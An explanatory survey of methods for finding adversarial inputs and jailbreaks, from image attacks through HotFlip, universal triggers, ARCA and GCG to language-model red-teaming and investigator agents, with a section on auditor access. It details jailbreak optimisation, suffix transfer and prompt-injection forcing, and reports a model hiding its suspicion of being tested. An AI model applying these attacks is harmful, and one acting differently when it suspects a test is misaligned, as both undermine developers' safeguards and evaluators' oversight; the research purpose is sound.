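# Finding inputs that make AI models fail, with and without interpretability tools

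## What is an adversarial input, and what can the searcher see of the model?

An adversarial input is an input that a person or a program has chosen to make an AI model fail. It might get a scam past a spam filter, or get a chatbot to explain something its developer trained it to refuse (an input that gets past a chatbot's safety rules is called a jailbreak). Developers and outside testers search for such inputs because a model can do well on every ordinary test and still fail badly on something rare. Some of their methods use only the model's outputs. Others use interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines as the attempt to work out what models learn and why they act as they do, instead of just watching what comes out. Experiments are needed to show whether interpretability finds failures that the outputs alone would not reveal, and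 the result depends heavily on what the searcher wants to find and how much of the model the searcher can see.

Research on adversarial inputs began with images. Between 2013 and 2015, researchers found that they could make an image classifier mislabel a photograph by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Pixels are numbers, so a program can compute whether to raise or lower each one, but a word can't be changed by a small amount, since no word lies a hundredth of the way from "kettle" to "teapot". In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) give this as the reason that the techniques that dominated attacks on vision systems worked less well on language models.

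### The search problem

Looking for an adversarial input is a search with four ingredients. There is an input space X, the set of inputs the searcher is willing to consider. There is a target model M, the model whose failures the searcher wants. A failure criterion C decides whether an output counts as a failure, and a budget B limits the queries, computing time or working hours. The task is then

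$$\text{find } x \in X \text{ such that } C(x, M(x)) = 1, \text{ at a cost of at most } B.$$

With a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces, there are about 10 to the power of 94 possible texts just 20 pieces long. No search can try more than a tiny fraction of them, so every method is a way of choosing where to look. The model may also answer the same input differently each time, in which case C holds only with some probability, and a failure that occurs once in a thousand draws is a different finding from one that occurs half the time.

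The failure criterion causes the most trouble in practice. It can be a fixed rule, a classifier, or another language model acting as judge. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods for attacking generative models, defines the attack success rate as the share of test cases that the criterion counts as successes. It notes that studies differ mainly in which criterion they use. Some look for stock apologies in the reply, and others ask a language model for a verdict. Two papers that each report 80% may therefore have measured different things. A search also looks for inputs that meet the criterion as written, so if the rule is "the reply contains no apology", it will return inputs that produce nonsense without an apology.

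### What there is to see inside

A language model reads text as tokens, each a word or a piece of one. It turns every token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector the model computes at a given layer and token position. The weights are the numbers that determine how each layer turns one set of activations into the next, and they are fixed at the end of training.

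At the end of the stack the model has a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the scores into token probabilities, the chance it gives each token of coming next:

$$p(t \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

It picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

A gradient measures how sensitive one number is to many others. Suppose a searcher wants the model to give answer y to input x. The number L(x) = −log p(y | x) gets smaller as that answer becomes more likely. The gradient of L with respect to the input lists how fast L changes as each entry of each input vector increases slightly, and a single backward pass through the network computes the whole list. Training uses the same calculation to adjust the weights, but a searcher uses it to change the text while keeping the weights fixed.

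| The searcher gets | What this allows |
|---|---|
| Text only | Writing inputs by hand, trial and error at scale, having another model propose inputs, trying inputs built on a substitute model |
| Token probabilities | All of that, plus telling a near miss from a complete miss |
| Gradients | Estimating the effect of a great many changes to the input at once |
| Activations | Reading internal states, and choosing or scoring inputs by what those states seem to represent |
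| Weights | Everything above without query limits, plus editing activations, retraining the model and building new interpretability tools for it |

A developer could grant the access in one row without granting the access in another, for example by providing activations but not gradients, or the reverse. A searcher can also work with a model's internals without holding a copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which the model stays on the developer's servers and the searcher runs calculations on it through an interface.

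Black-box access covers only a model's inputs and outputs, white-box access covers its full internals, and grey-box access covers anything in between. Papers use "grey-box" so differently that the term alone gives a reader very little idea of what a searcher could do. In Casper and colleagues' table of techniques, the grey-box column adds only searches guided by token probabilities. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, also count activations and retraining on the evaluator's own data as grey-box, although Casper is one of the paper's authors. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) applies the term to a company that holds the logs of a model it deploys but sees none of the model's internals.

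### One complaint at every level

Suppose a shop uses a language model to label customer reviews "positive" or "negative". A customer writes, "The kettle arrived cracked and nobody has answered my emails." The model correctly labels this "negative". The searcher wants a rewording that the model labels "positive" but any human reader would still take for a complaint. The failure criterion should require that the review remain a complaint, because "positive" would be the correct label if the rewording turned it into real praise.

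A searcher who sees only the model's text output gets one word per attempt. The review has ten words, so with a vocabulary of 50,000 (and one token per word, for simplicity) there are about 500,000 ways to replace a single word. If nearly all of them return "negative", the searcher can't tell which came closest to making the model fail. The searcher can make more or less educated guesses, such as trying sarcasm, double negatives, or praise for the courier before and after the complaint. Another option is to find a review that fools a different classifier whose weights are public and try it here, which Casper and colleagues call a transfer-based attack.

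Token probabilities let the searcher see which rewordings bring the model closer to an error, even when the label stays the same. For example, if the model gives "positive" a 2% chance on the original complaint and 9% on one rewording, the searcher knows to keep that rewording and build on it. Testing each candidate takes one query.

A gradient lets the searcher skip most of those runs. Let g be the gradient of L with respect to the vector at one word's position, where L falls as "positive" becomes likelier. Swapping the word with vector e for one with vector e′ changes L by roughly g · (e′ − e). One backward pass gives g for all ten positions, and a little arithmetic then estimates the change for all 500,000 replacements. The estimates are crude because the gradient describes very small changes to a vector, and swapping a word is a large one. So the searcher runs the few hundred most promising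 candidates through the model to see which ones lower L.

A searcher who can see the model's activations can take a different approach. They could compare activations across thousands of reviews and might find, for example, a pattern that appears both when customers are satisfied and when they are merely polite. This would suggest that polite complaints are a class of failing inputs, and the searcher could then write some and test them. The test is necessary because a pattern can be present in a model's activations without affecting its decision.

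A searcher who has the model's weights can check this by suppressing the politeness pattern while the model processes a courteous complaint and seeing whether the label returns to "negative".

### Gradients with and without a meaning

Gradient-based and interpretability-guided methods both need the model's weights, or an interface to a machine that has them, but they use the internal states differently. In a gradient-based search, the activations serve only as intermediate results in working back from the output to the input, and the searcher doesn't interpret them. In an interpretability-guided search, the searcher assigns a meaning to some internal state, such as "this direction tracks politeness", and uses that interpretation to choose or score inputs. The meaning usually comes from a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from the activations, or from a sparse autoencoder,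 a network that breaks an activation into a few features that people can often label.

The meaning is a claim that may be wrong, so a searcher guided by interpretability has an extra way to fail. But the meaning also gives the searcher a reason to expect similar inputs to work, which a gradient does not.

Interpretability-guided search is hard to distinguish from ordinary gradient-based search when the searcher uses a probe as the score. Suppose a probe computes s = w · h + b from an activation h, where w and b are numbers fitted so that s is high for satisfied customers and low for unhappy ones. A program can use gradients to increase s just as it would to increase the probability of "positive", and an observer who saw only the code might not notice the difference. The search counts as interpretability-guided because somebody has said what s stands for and chosen it for that reason. But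 if the examples used to fit the probe were sorted by the target model's own verdicts, s is little more than an early copy of the output, and the search is little different from an ordinary gradient-based one.

### Three things a searcher may be after

Most published attacks are designed to find a single failing input of any kind. One misjudged complaint is enough, and a second of a quite different kind is a bonus. The attack success rate is a good measure for this goal. Methods that search by increasing a score also suit it, because it doesn't matter which local maximum they reach.

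Recovering a planted trigger is a narrower task. If someone has tampered with the shop's training data so that the model labels any review naming a certain warehouse "positive", the searcher wants to find that name, and finding misclassified kettle complaints doesn't reveal it. A trigger can be recognized because it works almost regardless of the text around it, so the searcher looks for a piece of text t that flips the label when added to nearly any complaint. Half the warehouse's name may have no effect at all, so a searcher who has found that half gets no sign that it is close. The search may also return some other string that happens to flip labels. Only someone who knows the planted trigger can tell whether the search found it, so researchers score these methods on test models, which they have deliberately trained to have a known flaw.

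The hardest case is a behaviour that nobody has specified. For example, the classifier might mark reviews down whenever they mention a rival shop. A searcher who has never suspected this cannot write down a criterion C, and without C there is no quantity to maximise and no gradient to compute. The search has to find the criterion as well as the input, by producing a description of what the model does and examples that support it. A method is useful here if it suggests hypotheses, and a tool that is very good at flipping labels may not help at all.

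### Who gets to look inside

The developer of a commercial model decides how much of it outsiders can see, and people disagree about how much that should be. Casper and colleagues argued for white-box access in January 2024. They argue that the space of inputs is too large to search well with queries alone. They also point out that many black-box attacks are indirect versions of white-box ones, built with gradients on an open model and then transferred to the closed one. And a finite number of queries can show that a failure exists but cannot, without further assumptions, show that none does. They concede that some black-box methods are competitive against language models, but they say white-box search still helps because it produces strings that look like gibberish and that a human tester would be very unlikely to try.

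An algorithmic auditor answered them point by point the next month, in mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024). The auditor argues that an audit should establish whether something is going wrong, and that finding out why is the engineers' job. Auditors with a system's historical records also don't need invented inputs, because they can see how it treated actual people. This is persuasive for a system with years of decisions on file, but it helps much less with an unreleased model that has no history, or with a trigger that has never appeared in the records. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes the middle position that an informative audit requires at least black-box access, and that when an auditor needs more is an open question.

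A newer argument concerns models that recognise a test and behave better in it. The central example in Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) is Anthropic's analysis of its own model, Mythos Preview. Internal signs that the model suspected a test appeared at a rate of 6.5%, but the model stated this suspicion at a rate of only 0.8%. An evaluator who reads only the text would miss most of those cases. Apollo has an interest in the outcome because it evaluates models for the large developers, but both rates come from Anthropic.

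Developers worry about leaks, and they have some reason to. Charnock and colleagues point out that token probabilities alone can reveal details of a model's architecture, and that activations and gradients make reverse engineering easier. They think that remote interfaces and on-site work can contain most of the risk. Some developers have begun to try this. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, roughly the same access as its own risk assessment staff, except to the model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering four outside assessors, including Apollo and METR. It offers resources including model checkpoints, source code and training data, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. Access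 to checkpoints doesn't necessarily let an assessor see inside the model. Charnock and colleagues list checkpoints under black-box access, since an evaluator may be allowed only to query a saved version of a model.

By December, Apollo's Alex Meinke was publicly complaining that OpenAI had interpreted the scope of the evaluation too narrowly. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the offer. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), neither named a specific request that OpenAI had turned down.

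## How do gradient-based methods construct a failing input?

A gradient-based method usually builds a failing input in rounds. In each round, it computes the gradient and uses it to change the input. Researchers first did this with images.

### Many small steps

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the simplest version, the fast gradient sign method. Let J(x, y) be the model's loss on an image x with correct label y, so that J grows as the correct label becomes less likely. The altered image is

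$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$$

Every pixel moves by the same small amount ε, up if a higher value would increase the loss and down if a lower value would.

These changes add up because there are so many pixels. Take a linear model with score w · x, whose weights have an average size of m. Moving each of n pixels by ε in the harmful direction changes the score by εmn. With 150,000 pixel values, m = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, each pixel shifts the score by only 0.001 on average, but together they shift it by 150. Random noise of the same size has far less effect, since about half of it pushes the score the other way. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks are close enough to linear for small changes to add up in the same way. In their test on handwritten digits, a single step made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images. Each pixel moved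 by a quarter of the full brightness range, which is visible, but the digits were still easy to read.

A single step relies on the slope at the original image, and the slope changes along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the work of Aleksander Madry and colleagues, takes smaller steps of size α and measures the slope again after each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J(x^t, y))\right)$$

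The projection Π moves any pixel that has changed by more than ε back to that limit. Repeated small steps had already outperformed one large step by the time *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* appeared in 2016, and PGD has since become the standard benchmark attack for defences, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025). *Finite Gaussian Neurons* (2023) reports that Madry's group found that searches from different random starting points ended in similar local maxima. So when PGD fails to fool an image classifier, that is some evidence that no other gradient search would do much better, though this doesn't hold for text.

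### Swapping one token for another

Adding a small step to the vector for "cracked" gives a vector that belongs to no word, so nobody can type it into the shop's review form. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) avoids this by keeping the input as real text throughout and using the gradient only to rank possible swaps.

The ranking uses the swap estimate from the kettle example, which is a first-order Taylor approximation. If token b, with vector e_b, replaces token a, with vector e_a, at position i, where the gradient of L is g_i, then

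$$L(x \text{ with } b \text{ at } i) \approx L(x) + (e_b - e_a) \cdot g_i$$

The second term determines the ranking. The searcher runs the best-ranked swaps through the model, keeps the one with the lowest true loss, and starts again from the new text.

This example replaces "cracked" with "imperfect" in the cracked-kettle complaint, using invented numbers and word vectors with only two entries. The classifier gives "positive" a 2% chance, so L = −ln 0.02 = 3.91. "Cracked" has the vector (1.0, 0.5), and the gradient there is (0.6, −0.4). "Imperfect" has the vector (−0.5, 1.5), so the difference is (−1.5, 1.0) and the estimated change in L is 0.6 × (−1.5) + (−0.4) × 1.0 = −1.30.

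| Replacement for "cracked" | Vector | Estimated change in L | True change in L | New chance of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chipped | (0.6, 0.9) | −0.40 | −0.33 | 2.8% |
| imperfect | (−0.5, 1.5) | −1.30 | −0.91 | 5.0% |
| leaking | (−2.0, 2.0) | −2.40 | +0.29 | 1.5% |
| late | (3.5, 3.0) | +0.50 | −1.60 | 9.9% |

The gradient ranks "leaking" first, but that swap makes matters worse. The vector for "leaking" is far from the one for "cracked", and the slope at one point is a poor guide to the loss at a distant one. A searcher who tests the top three will notice this and keep "imperfect", but will never test "late", the best of the four, because the gradient underrates it. Testing candidates protects the searcher from swaps the gradient overrates, but not from missing those it underrates.

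Ebrahimi and colleagues mostly swapped characters, in effect inserting typos. They used a beam search, which carries several partly edited texts forward at once. Their attack made a news classifier that read text character by character mislabel more than 90% of articles, even when they counted only errors the model made with 90% confidence. The edits barely affected human readers, whose median accuracy at labelling the articles fell from 87.5% to 85.7%. Swapping whole words was much harder. When the replacement had to keep the meaning of the sentence, they could make a film-review classifier fail on only 41 reviews, or 2% of those it had labelled correctly.

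### One string for every input

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, left the original text alone and put a few extra tokens in front of it. They wanted one string t that would work on any input, so they minimised the average loss over a dataset:

$$\min_t \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[L(\tilde{y}, f(t; x))\right]$$

Here ỹ is the target wrong label and f(t; x) is the model's output on the text with t in front. The swap formula stays the same, except that g is now an average over a batch of inputs. Adding three words to the front of positive film reviews cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. The researchers had to ban words that express sentiment, because the search could otherwise have returned an insult, and a review that begins with an insult is arguably negative.

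In another task, the model had to judge whether one sentence followed from another. Adding one word made it label 99.43% of the sentences that did follow as contradictions. The most effective words matched known quirks of the training data, so the search also revealed a shortcut the model had learned. These were small classifiers that nobody would deploy today, but later researchers have adapted the method to look for deliberately planted triggers.

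### Searching for the output as well

A classifier has a short list of possible outputs, and the searcher can simply name the wrong one. A chatbot can write anything, and an auditor may know what sort of reply would be alarming without knowing its wording. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, therefore searched for the prompt x and the output o together:

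$$\max_{x,\,o} \; \phi(x, o) + \lambda \log p(o \mid x)$$

The score φ measures how well the prompt-output pair fits a description, such as "harmless prompt, toxic output". The second term keeps the search to outputs the model would produce, and λ sets the balance between the two terms.

ARCA changes one token at a time and improves on the plain swap score in two ways. First, when ARCA changes an output token, the gradient contains information only about later tokens, and it is zero for the last token. ARCA therefore also uses the probability of each possible token given the preceding text, which one forward pass computes exactly for the whole vocabulary. Second, it averages gradients taken at several random tokens instead of using only the gradient at the current token, because the approximation is less accurate for candidates farther from the token where the gradient was taken.

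The main models tested were GPT-2 and GPT-J, which are now only of historical interest. ARCA found hundreds of inoffensive prompts about celebrities that GPT-2 completed with abuse, and French prompts that it continued in English. It also found prompts that led to mistakes, such as one about an Oklahoma senator that the model completed with the name of a Texas senator. AutoPrompt, an older token-swap method from 2020, found no pairs that met the toxicity condition. ARCA was an early case of a program finding input-output pairs that nobody had written down in advance, which is closer to an audit than to a jailbreak. But the researchers still had to think of looking for French prompts with English continuations before the search could start, and they list failures that no single objective can describe as an open problem.

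### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

Most later work builds on *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023). Their method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), adds a suffix to a request that a chatbot would normally refuse. The loss it minimizes is the negative log probability that the reply opens with a phrase agreeing to the request and restating it. They did not specify the rest of the reply because they expected that a model that had started to comply would usually continue.

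Each round of GCG goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at every position in the suffix.
2. At each position, shortlist the tokens with the best estimated effect.
3. Draw a random batch of single swaps from all the shortlists and measure the true loss of each.
4. Make the swap with the lowest loss.

AutoPrompt works almost the same way as GCG, but it picks one position first and tests swaps only there. This small difference has a large effect. With the same number of tests per round, GCG made Llama-2-7B-Chat output an exact target string in 57% of cases, against 3% for AutoPrompt. GBDA, which adjusts probabilities over the whole vocabulary and takes the most likely token at each position, succeeded in 0%. Zou and colleagues find a suffix that works on many requests by adding up the losses over several of them, bringing in a new request only when the current suffix works on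 the earlier ones. Subspace Rerouting, an interpretability-guided method, later reused the GCG step with a different score.

### A low loss without a failure

Agreeing to a harmful request is only a proxy for fulfilling it. If the target were a single agreeable word, a suffix that cancels the request and asks for a joke would also satisfy it. To avoid this, Zou and colleagues use a target phrase that repeats the request.

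This precaution doesn't always work. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) fitted one GCG suffix to 25 harmful requests and tried it on two Qwen2.5 models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters. Both models complied and then wrote about unrelated topics such as Marvel characters or fitness tips. Their replies scored below 0.05 for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.28 for Llama-3.1-8B.

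Jones and colleagues had run into the same problem when they used a neural toxicity classifier in ARCA's objective. The search found non-toxic text that the classifier scored as toxic, so they switched to a cruder word-by-word score that was harder to exploit.

The failure criterion can also inflate the reported success rate when finished attacks are scored. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) scored the same GCG attacks in two ways. Against Qwen2.5-0.5B, the attack success rate was 93.3% when any reply without a stock refusal counted as a success, and 62.6% when GPT-4o judged whether the reply was harmful. For Llama-3.2-1B, the rates were 68.7% and 39.9%.

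### Misleading gradients and dead ends

*ADAPT* (2026), a paper on finding text that strongly activates a chosen internal feature, compared GCG's estimated ranking of token swaps with their true effects and found the ranking noisy. Many of the shortlisted tokens were hardly better than chance. But a few of the top-ranked ones were extremely good, which is enough for a method that tests a large batch and keeps only the best. *GlitchMiner* (2024) similarly describes AutoPrompt and GCG as methods that make up for poor estimates with large batches.

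*Large Language Models as Model Organisms for Human Associative Learning* (2025) used token swaps to find pairs of words with a chosen degree of similarity inside a model. In the earlier layers, picking the tokens with the most negative gradients did not reliably lower the loss. The paper compares this to taking steps that are too large. To fix it, the method excluded the tokens with the most extreme gradients and rejected any swap that brought too little improvement.

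A search can also get stuck on a string that no single swap improves, even though a much better string exists. In Zou and colleagues' experiments on Llama-2-7B-Chat, suffixes fitted to one request at a time worked for 56% of requests, while one suffix fitted to 25 requests worked for 84% of new ones. The two samples of requests differ, but the gap suggests that the single-request searches often missed a suffix that would have worked.

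*Claudini* (2026) provides a more striking example. It compares more than 30 GCG-type methods on the deliberately meaningless task of finding 15 tokens that make a model output 10 random tokens. An instruction to repeat those 10 tokens would solve the task, but of all the AI agents that the researchers set to designing better search algorithms, only GPT-5.5 found this solution.

A failed search is therefore weak evidence that no failing input exists. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) proposes testing the search itself on cases built by brute force so that a failing input certainly exists, which means any miss is a failure of the search. At the time, automatic attacks on chatbots mostly failed, which could have meant that the chatbots were robust. GCG appeared a month later and showed that many of them were not.

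### Strings nobody would type

GCG's suffixes are usually gibberish because the loss doesn't reward readable text. The examples in *Inverse Language Modeling towards Robust and Grounded LLMs* (2025) are meaningless strings of word fragments. Such suffixes are easy to filter out. They also limit what an auditor learns, because a gibberish string shows that the model can fail but not which ordinary customers might trigger the same failure.

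The usual remedy is to reward fluency. Jones and colleagues added a term to the objective for how probable each prompt token is given the ones before it, and set the first few words by hand. Researchers have tried to make universal triggers read naturally at least since *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020), and *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) has the same aim for sentiment classifiers.

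*Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) takes its candidate replacements from a diffusion language model so that they are already plausible text. In its comparison, GCG scored 0% on Llama-3-8B, but every method had a one-hour limit, and the paper acknowledges that GCG may have needed longer.

### Cost, transfer and newer models

GCG needs a lot of computation because every round runs a batch of candidates through the model. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) counts the arithmetic operations an attack needs before it succeeds on half of a set of harmful requests. GCG needed 20 trillion operations on the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) and 400 trillion on the 7-billion-parameter one. Most of this increase comes from the larger model using 14 times as much computation per pass, and only a little from the attack needing more rounds, so the larger model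 is not 20 times as robust.

*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) tries to save computation by training a small predictor to estimate the gradient from the model's activations, so the attack needs no backward pass. According to Ehghaghi and colleagues, the backward pass makes up only about 2% of a GCG round, so the saving should be small unless the search also tests fewer candidates.

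Outsiders rarely have access to the gradients of commercial models, so GCG attacks on these models rely on suffixes that transfer from open ones. In 2023, Zou and colleagues fitted several suffixes to the open models Vicuna and Guanaco. At least one of the suffixes worked for 86.6% of requests to GPT-3.5, 46.9% of requests to GPT-4 and 2.1% of requests to Claude 2. They suspected that the GPT models were more vulnerable because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's replies. They also found that transfer improved during the first half of the optimisation and then declined, as the suffix became too specific to the models it was fitted to.

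Those commercial models are long superseded, and a newer result is much weaker. Suffixes that Ehghaghi and colleagues transferred from another model to Qwen3-8B worked for 15% of requests. The paper's text and table give different source models, so it is hard to say how closely the source was related to Qwen3-8B.

Direct attacks on newer open models have had mixed results. Tan and colleagues got harmful replies from GPT-OSS-20B for only 4% of safety prompts and 12% of coding prompts. They attribute the low rates to the model's size, but the three models they tested came from different developers and their runs were short. Ehghaghi and colleagues ran GCG for only ten rounds, compared with the hundreds Zou and colleagues had used. It succeeded on 36% of requests to Qwen3-4B and 67% of requests to a version of the same model with extra safety training. The extra training did help against attacks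 written in ordinary language, so it seems to have protected the model against only some kinds of search.

*Claudini* gives another reason to distrust low attack success rates, because it shows that a model that withstands plain GCG may still fall to a better algorithm with the same access and budget. Its AI agents mostly recombined parts of existing GCG variants. On the random-token task, the best resulting algorithm reached a tenth of the loss of the best conventionally tuned variant. The researchers then used it to plant text in the input of a 70-billion-parameter model that its developers had trained to ignore such text. It forced the chosen output in all 50 test cases, while the best older method succeeded in 82%.

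For someone who wants only a single jailbreak, the gradient may not be worth computing. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, Ehghaghi and colleagues compared GCG with two methods that use only the model's replies: a set of ready-made prompt templates, and a second language model that keeps rewriting the request. Within ten attempts, the templates succeeded on 94% of requests and the rewriting method on 97%, while GCG succeeded on 73%. To succeed on half the requests, the templates took about 23 trillion operations and the rewriting method about 39 trillion, compared with 400 trillion for GCG.

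## How do methods that see only outputs find failures?

An output-only method has no gradient to follow, so its success depends mostly on which inputs it tries. Most such methods use a second language model to write the inputs. This model writes fluent text by default, so it rarely produces gibberish as GCG does. But it also tends to write ordinary questions, most of which a well-trained target model answers well. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to make it write questions that are more likely to cause failures, without repeating the same one.

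### One model questions another

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, started this line of work at DeepMind. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its faults before someone else does. Their procedure has three steps:

1. One language model writes a large number of test questions.
2. The target model answers them.
3. A classifier flags the answers that count as failures.

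The target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model that is now obsolete. Gopher also generated the questions. A smaller version of Gopher, trained on conversations in which people had tried to provoke chatbots, classified each reply as offensive or not. The method doesn't need gradients, so the failure criterion can be a trained network like this one or a few lines of code that look for a social security number.

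The researchers compared four ways of writing the questions. In the zero-shot version, they gave Gopher the heading of a numbered list of questions to ask someone and let it write questions until they had half a million different ones. The chatbot replied offensively to 18,444 of them (3.7%).

The few-shot version puts five of the earlier questions into the list before Gopher continues it. It picks each with a probability proportional to e^(r/T), where r is the classifier's score for the reply and T is 0.1. A question whose reply scored 0.9 is therefore e^8, or about 3,000, times as likely to be picked as one whose reply scored 0.1.

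The supervised version trains Gopher on the zero-shot questions that led to offensive replies. The reinforcement learning version trains that model further to maximise the average offensiveness of the replies it provokes, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

| Question writer | Replies flagged as offensive | Variety of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | Highest |
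| Few-shot | More than zero-shot | About the same as zero-shot |
| Supervised | About the same as few-shot | Lower |
| Reinforcement learning, weakest penalty | Over 40% | Very low |

With the weakest penalty, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". Questions about what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it tended to produce unpleasant answers, so the model learned to generate few others.

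The best version depends on the searcher's goal. Someone who wants to know how badly the chatbot can behave under pressure might choose reinforcement learning. A developer who wants a list of things to fix gets more from the 18,444 zero-shot failures. Perez and colleagues sorted these into 100 clusters and found, for example, a group of questions whose dubious premises the chatbot accepted.

They also compared the method with paid human testers. With a stronger penalty, the reinforcement learning questions were about as varied as the human ones and about as likely to get an offensive reply. But the two methods found partly different faults. Of the 100 phrases that most strongly signalled an offensive reply, 37 never appeared in the human testers' conversations. Of the testers' own questions, 36% were offensive, compared with 2.3% of the zero-shot ones.

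Researchers can check saved replies for a new kind of failure with very little extra work. Perez and colleagues searched the same half million replies for runs of 13 words copied from Gopher's training data and found 1,709. Changing the heading of the question list took only slightly more work. With a heading for questions about phone numbers, 3,206 of 100,000 replies contained a phone number, and the chatbot gave some real helpline numbers and a hospital's number as its own. The same test for home addresses produced one address, which was invented. The researchers concluded that the risk of the chatbot giving out real addresses was low, though the test covers only the kinds of questions that Gopher wrote.

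One of their experiments came close to finding a failure that nobody had specified. The researchers had decided in advance to look for offensive replies about groups of people, but they hadn't chosen which groups. They had Gopher write 10,000 names of groups, as well as question templates to put them in, and measured how often the chatbot was offensive about each group. It was harshest about majority groups such as white men, and the researchers suspected that the chatbot's instructions had caused this.

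### Rewarding new questions

The model's repeated questions about invisibility follow from its training objective. If one question provokes the worst replies on average, a model trained to make replies as bad as possible on average should generate that question every time. The penalty only pulls the model back towards the questions it would have generated before training.

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, added a reward for asking something new. Their question writer π receives an opening text z and writes a question x, the target model p replies with y, and training maximises

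$$\mathbb{E}\Big[R(y) - \beta D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \lambda_E \log \pi(x \mid z) + \sum_i \lambda_i B_i(x)\Big]$$

R(y) is the classifier's score for the reply. The second term is the usual penalty for moving away from the original model π_ref. The third term, the entropy bonus, is larger for less likely questions, so it rewards randomness. The B terms reward novelty, and the λ weights set how much each of these bonuses counts.

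There are two novelty terms, and both compare the new question with the set 𝒳 of all the questions written so far in training:

$$B_{\text{SelfBLEU}}(x) = -\sum_{n=1}^{K} \text{SelfBLEU}_{\mathcal{X}}(x, n) \qquad B_{\text{Cos}}(x) = -\sum_{x' \in \mathcal{X}} \cos\big(\phi(x), \phi(x')\big)$$

SelfBLEU measures how many n-word sequences the question shares with earlier ones. In the other term, φ turns a question into a vector that reflects its meaning, and the cosine of two vectors is close to 1 when they point in similar directions. A reworded version of an old question can score well on the SelfBLEU term but will do badly on the cosine term.

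As an example with invented numbers, suppose another invisibility question would earn R = 0.9 and a question about school lunches would earn 0.6. On reward alone, the question writer would always do better to ask about invisibility. But if the invisibility question has a novelty score of −0.8 and the lunch question −0.1, with a weight of 1, the totals are 0.1 and 0.5, so the question writer does better to ask about lunches. As it asks more about lunches, the total for lunch questions falls too.

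Rewarding novelty differs from adding randomness because a random question writer has no record of what it has already asked. Hong and colleagues tried a higher sampling temperature, which makes unlikely words more common. Variety rose but stayed well below the level reached with the novelty terms. The entropy bonus alone made no difference to variety in wording. They also tested an older idea, rewarding variety in the target's replies, which worked less well because a question writer can keep repeating old questions that get varied answers.

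The novelty terms increased both the variety of questions and the number of toxic replies from two instruction-following models. Hong and colleagues suggest that exploration helped because failures were hard to find in these models. They then tested Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had given no toxic replies to a standard set of prompts. A question-writing model with only 137 million parameters found 196 prompts that produced replies the classifier labeled toxic.

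That last number is somewhat doubtful. One of the four examples in the paper's main text is a reply explaining that a language model can't become a doctor, which the classifier assigned a 94% probability of being toxic. Another denies that college football is a real activity. These replies are silly, but few people would call them toxic. ARCA's search had the same problem, and the novelty terms could make it worse because they give the search a bonus for each new kind of classifier mistake it finds.

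### Working back from a failure to a prompt

Each of these question writers learns to provoke one kind of failure, whereas an investigator model takes the failure as input and writes a prompt meant to cause it. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025), from the nonprofit lab Transluce, describes two versions of the task. In string elicitation, the target model must produce an exact text, while in rubric-based elicitation, it can produce any reply that fits a plain-language description.

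The aim in the string version is to sample prompts x in proportion to their probability given the reply y. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(x \mid y) \propto p(x)\, p_M(y \mid x)$$

where p(x) is the probability of x as ordinary text and p_M(y | x) is the chance that the target model M replies with y. The first factor rules out most gibberish. Suppose a meaningless string has a prior probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ and produces the reply 90% of the time, while a plain question has a prior of 10⁻¹² and produces it 1% of the time. The plain question wins by a huge margin. GCG's objective contains only the second factor, so it would choose the string.

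Most of the computation for an investigator happens during training, after which it can write prompts for many different replies without a new search for each. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, the investigator starts as a pretrained language model, which keeps its prompts fluent. It is then trained on supervised examples, followed by DPO, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

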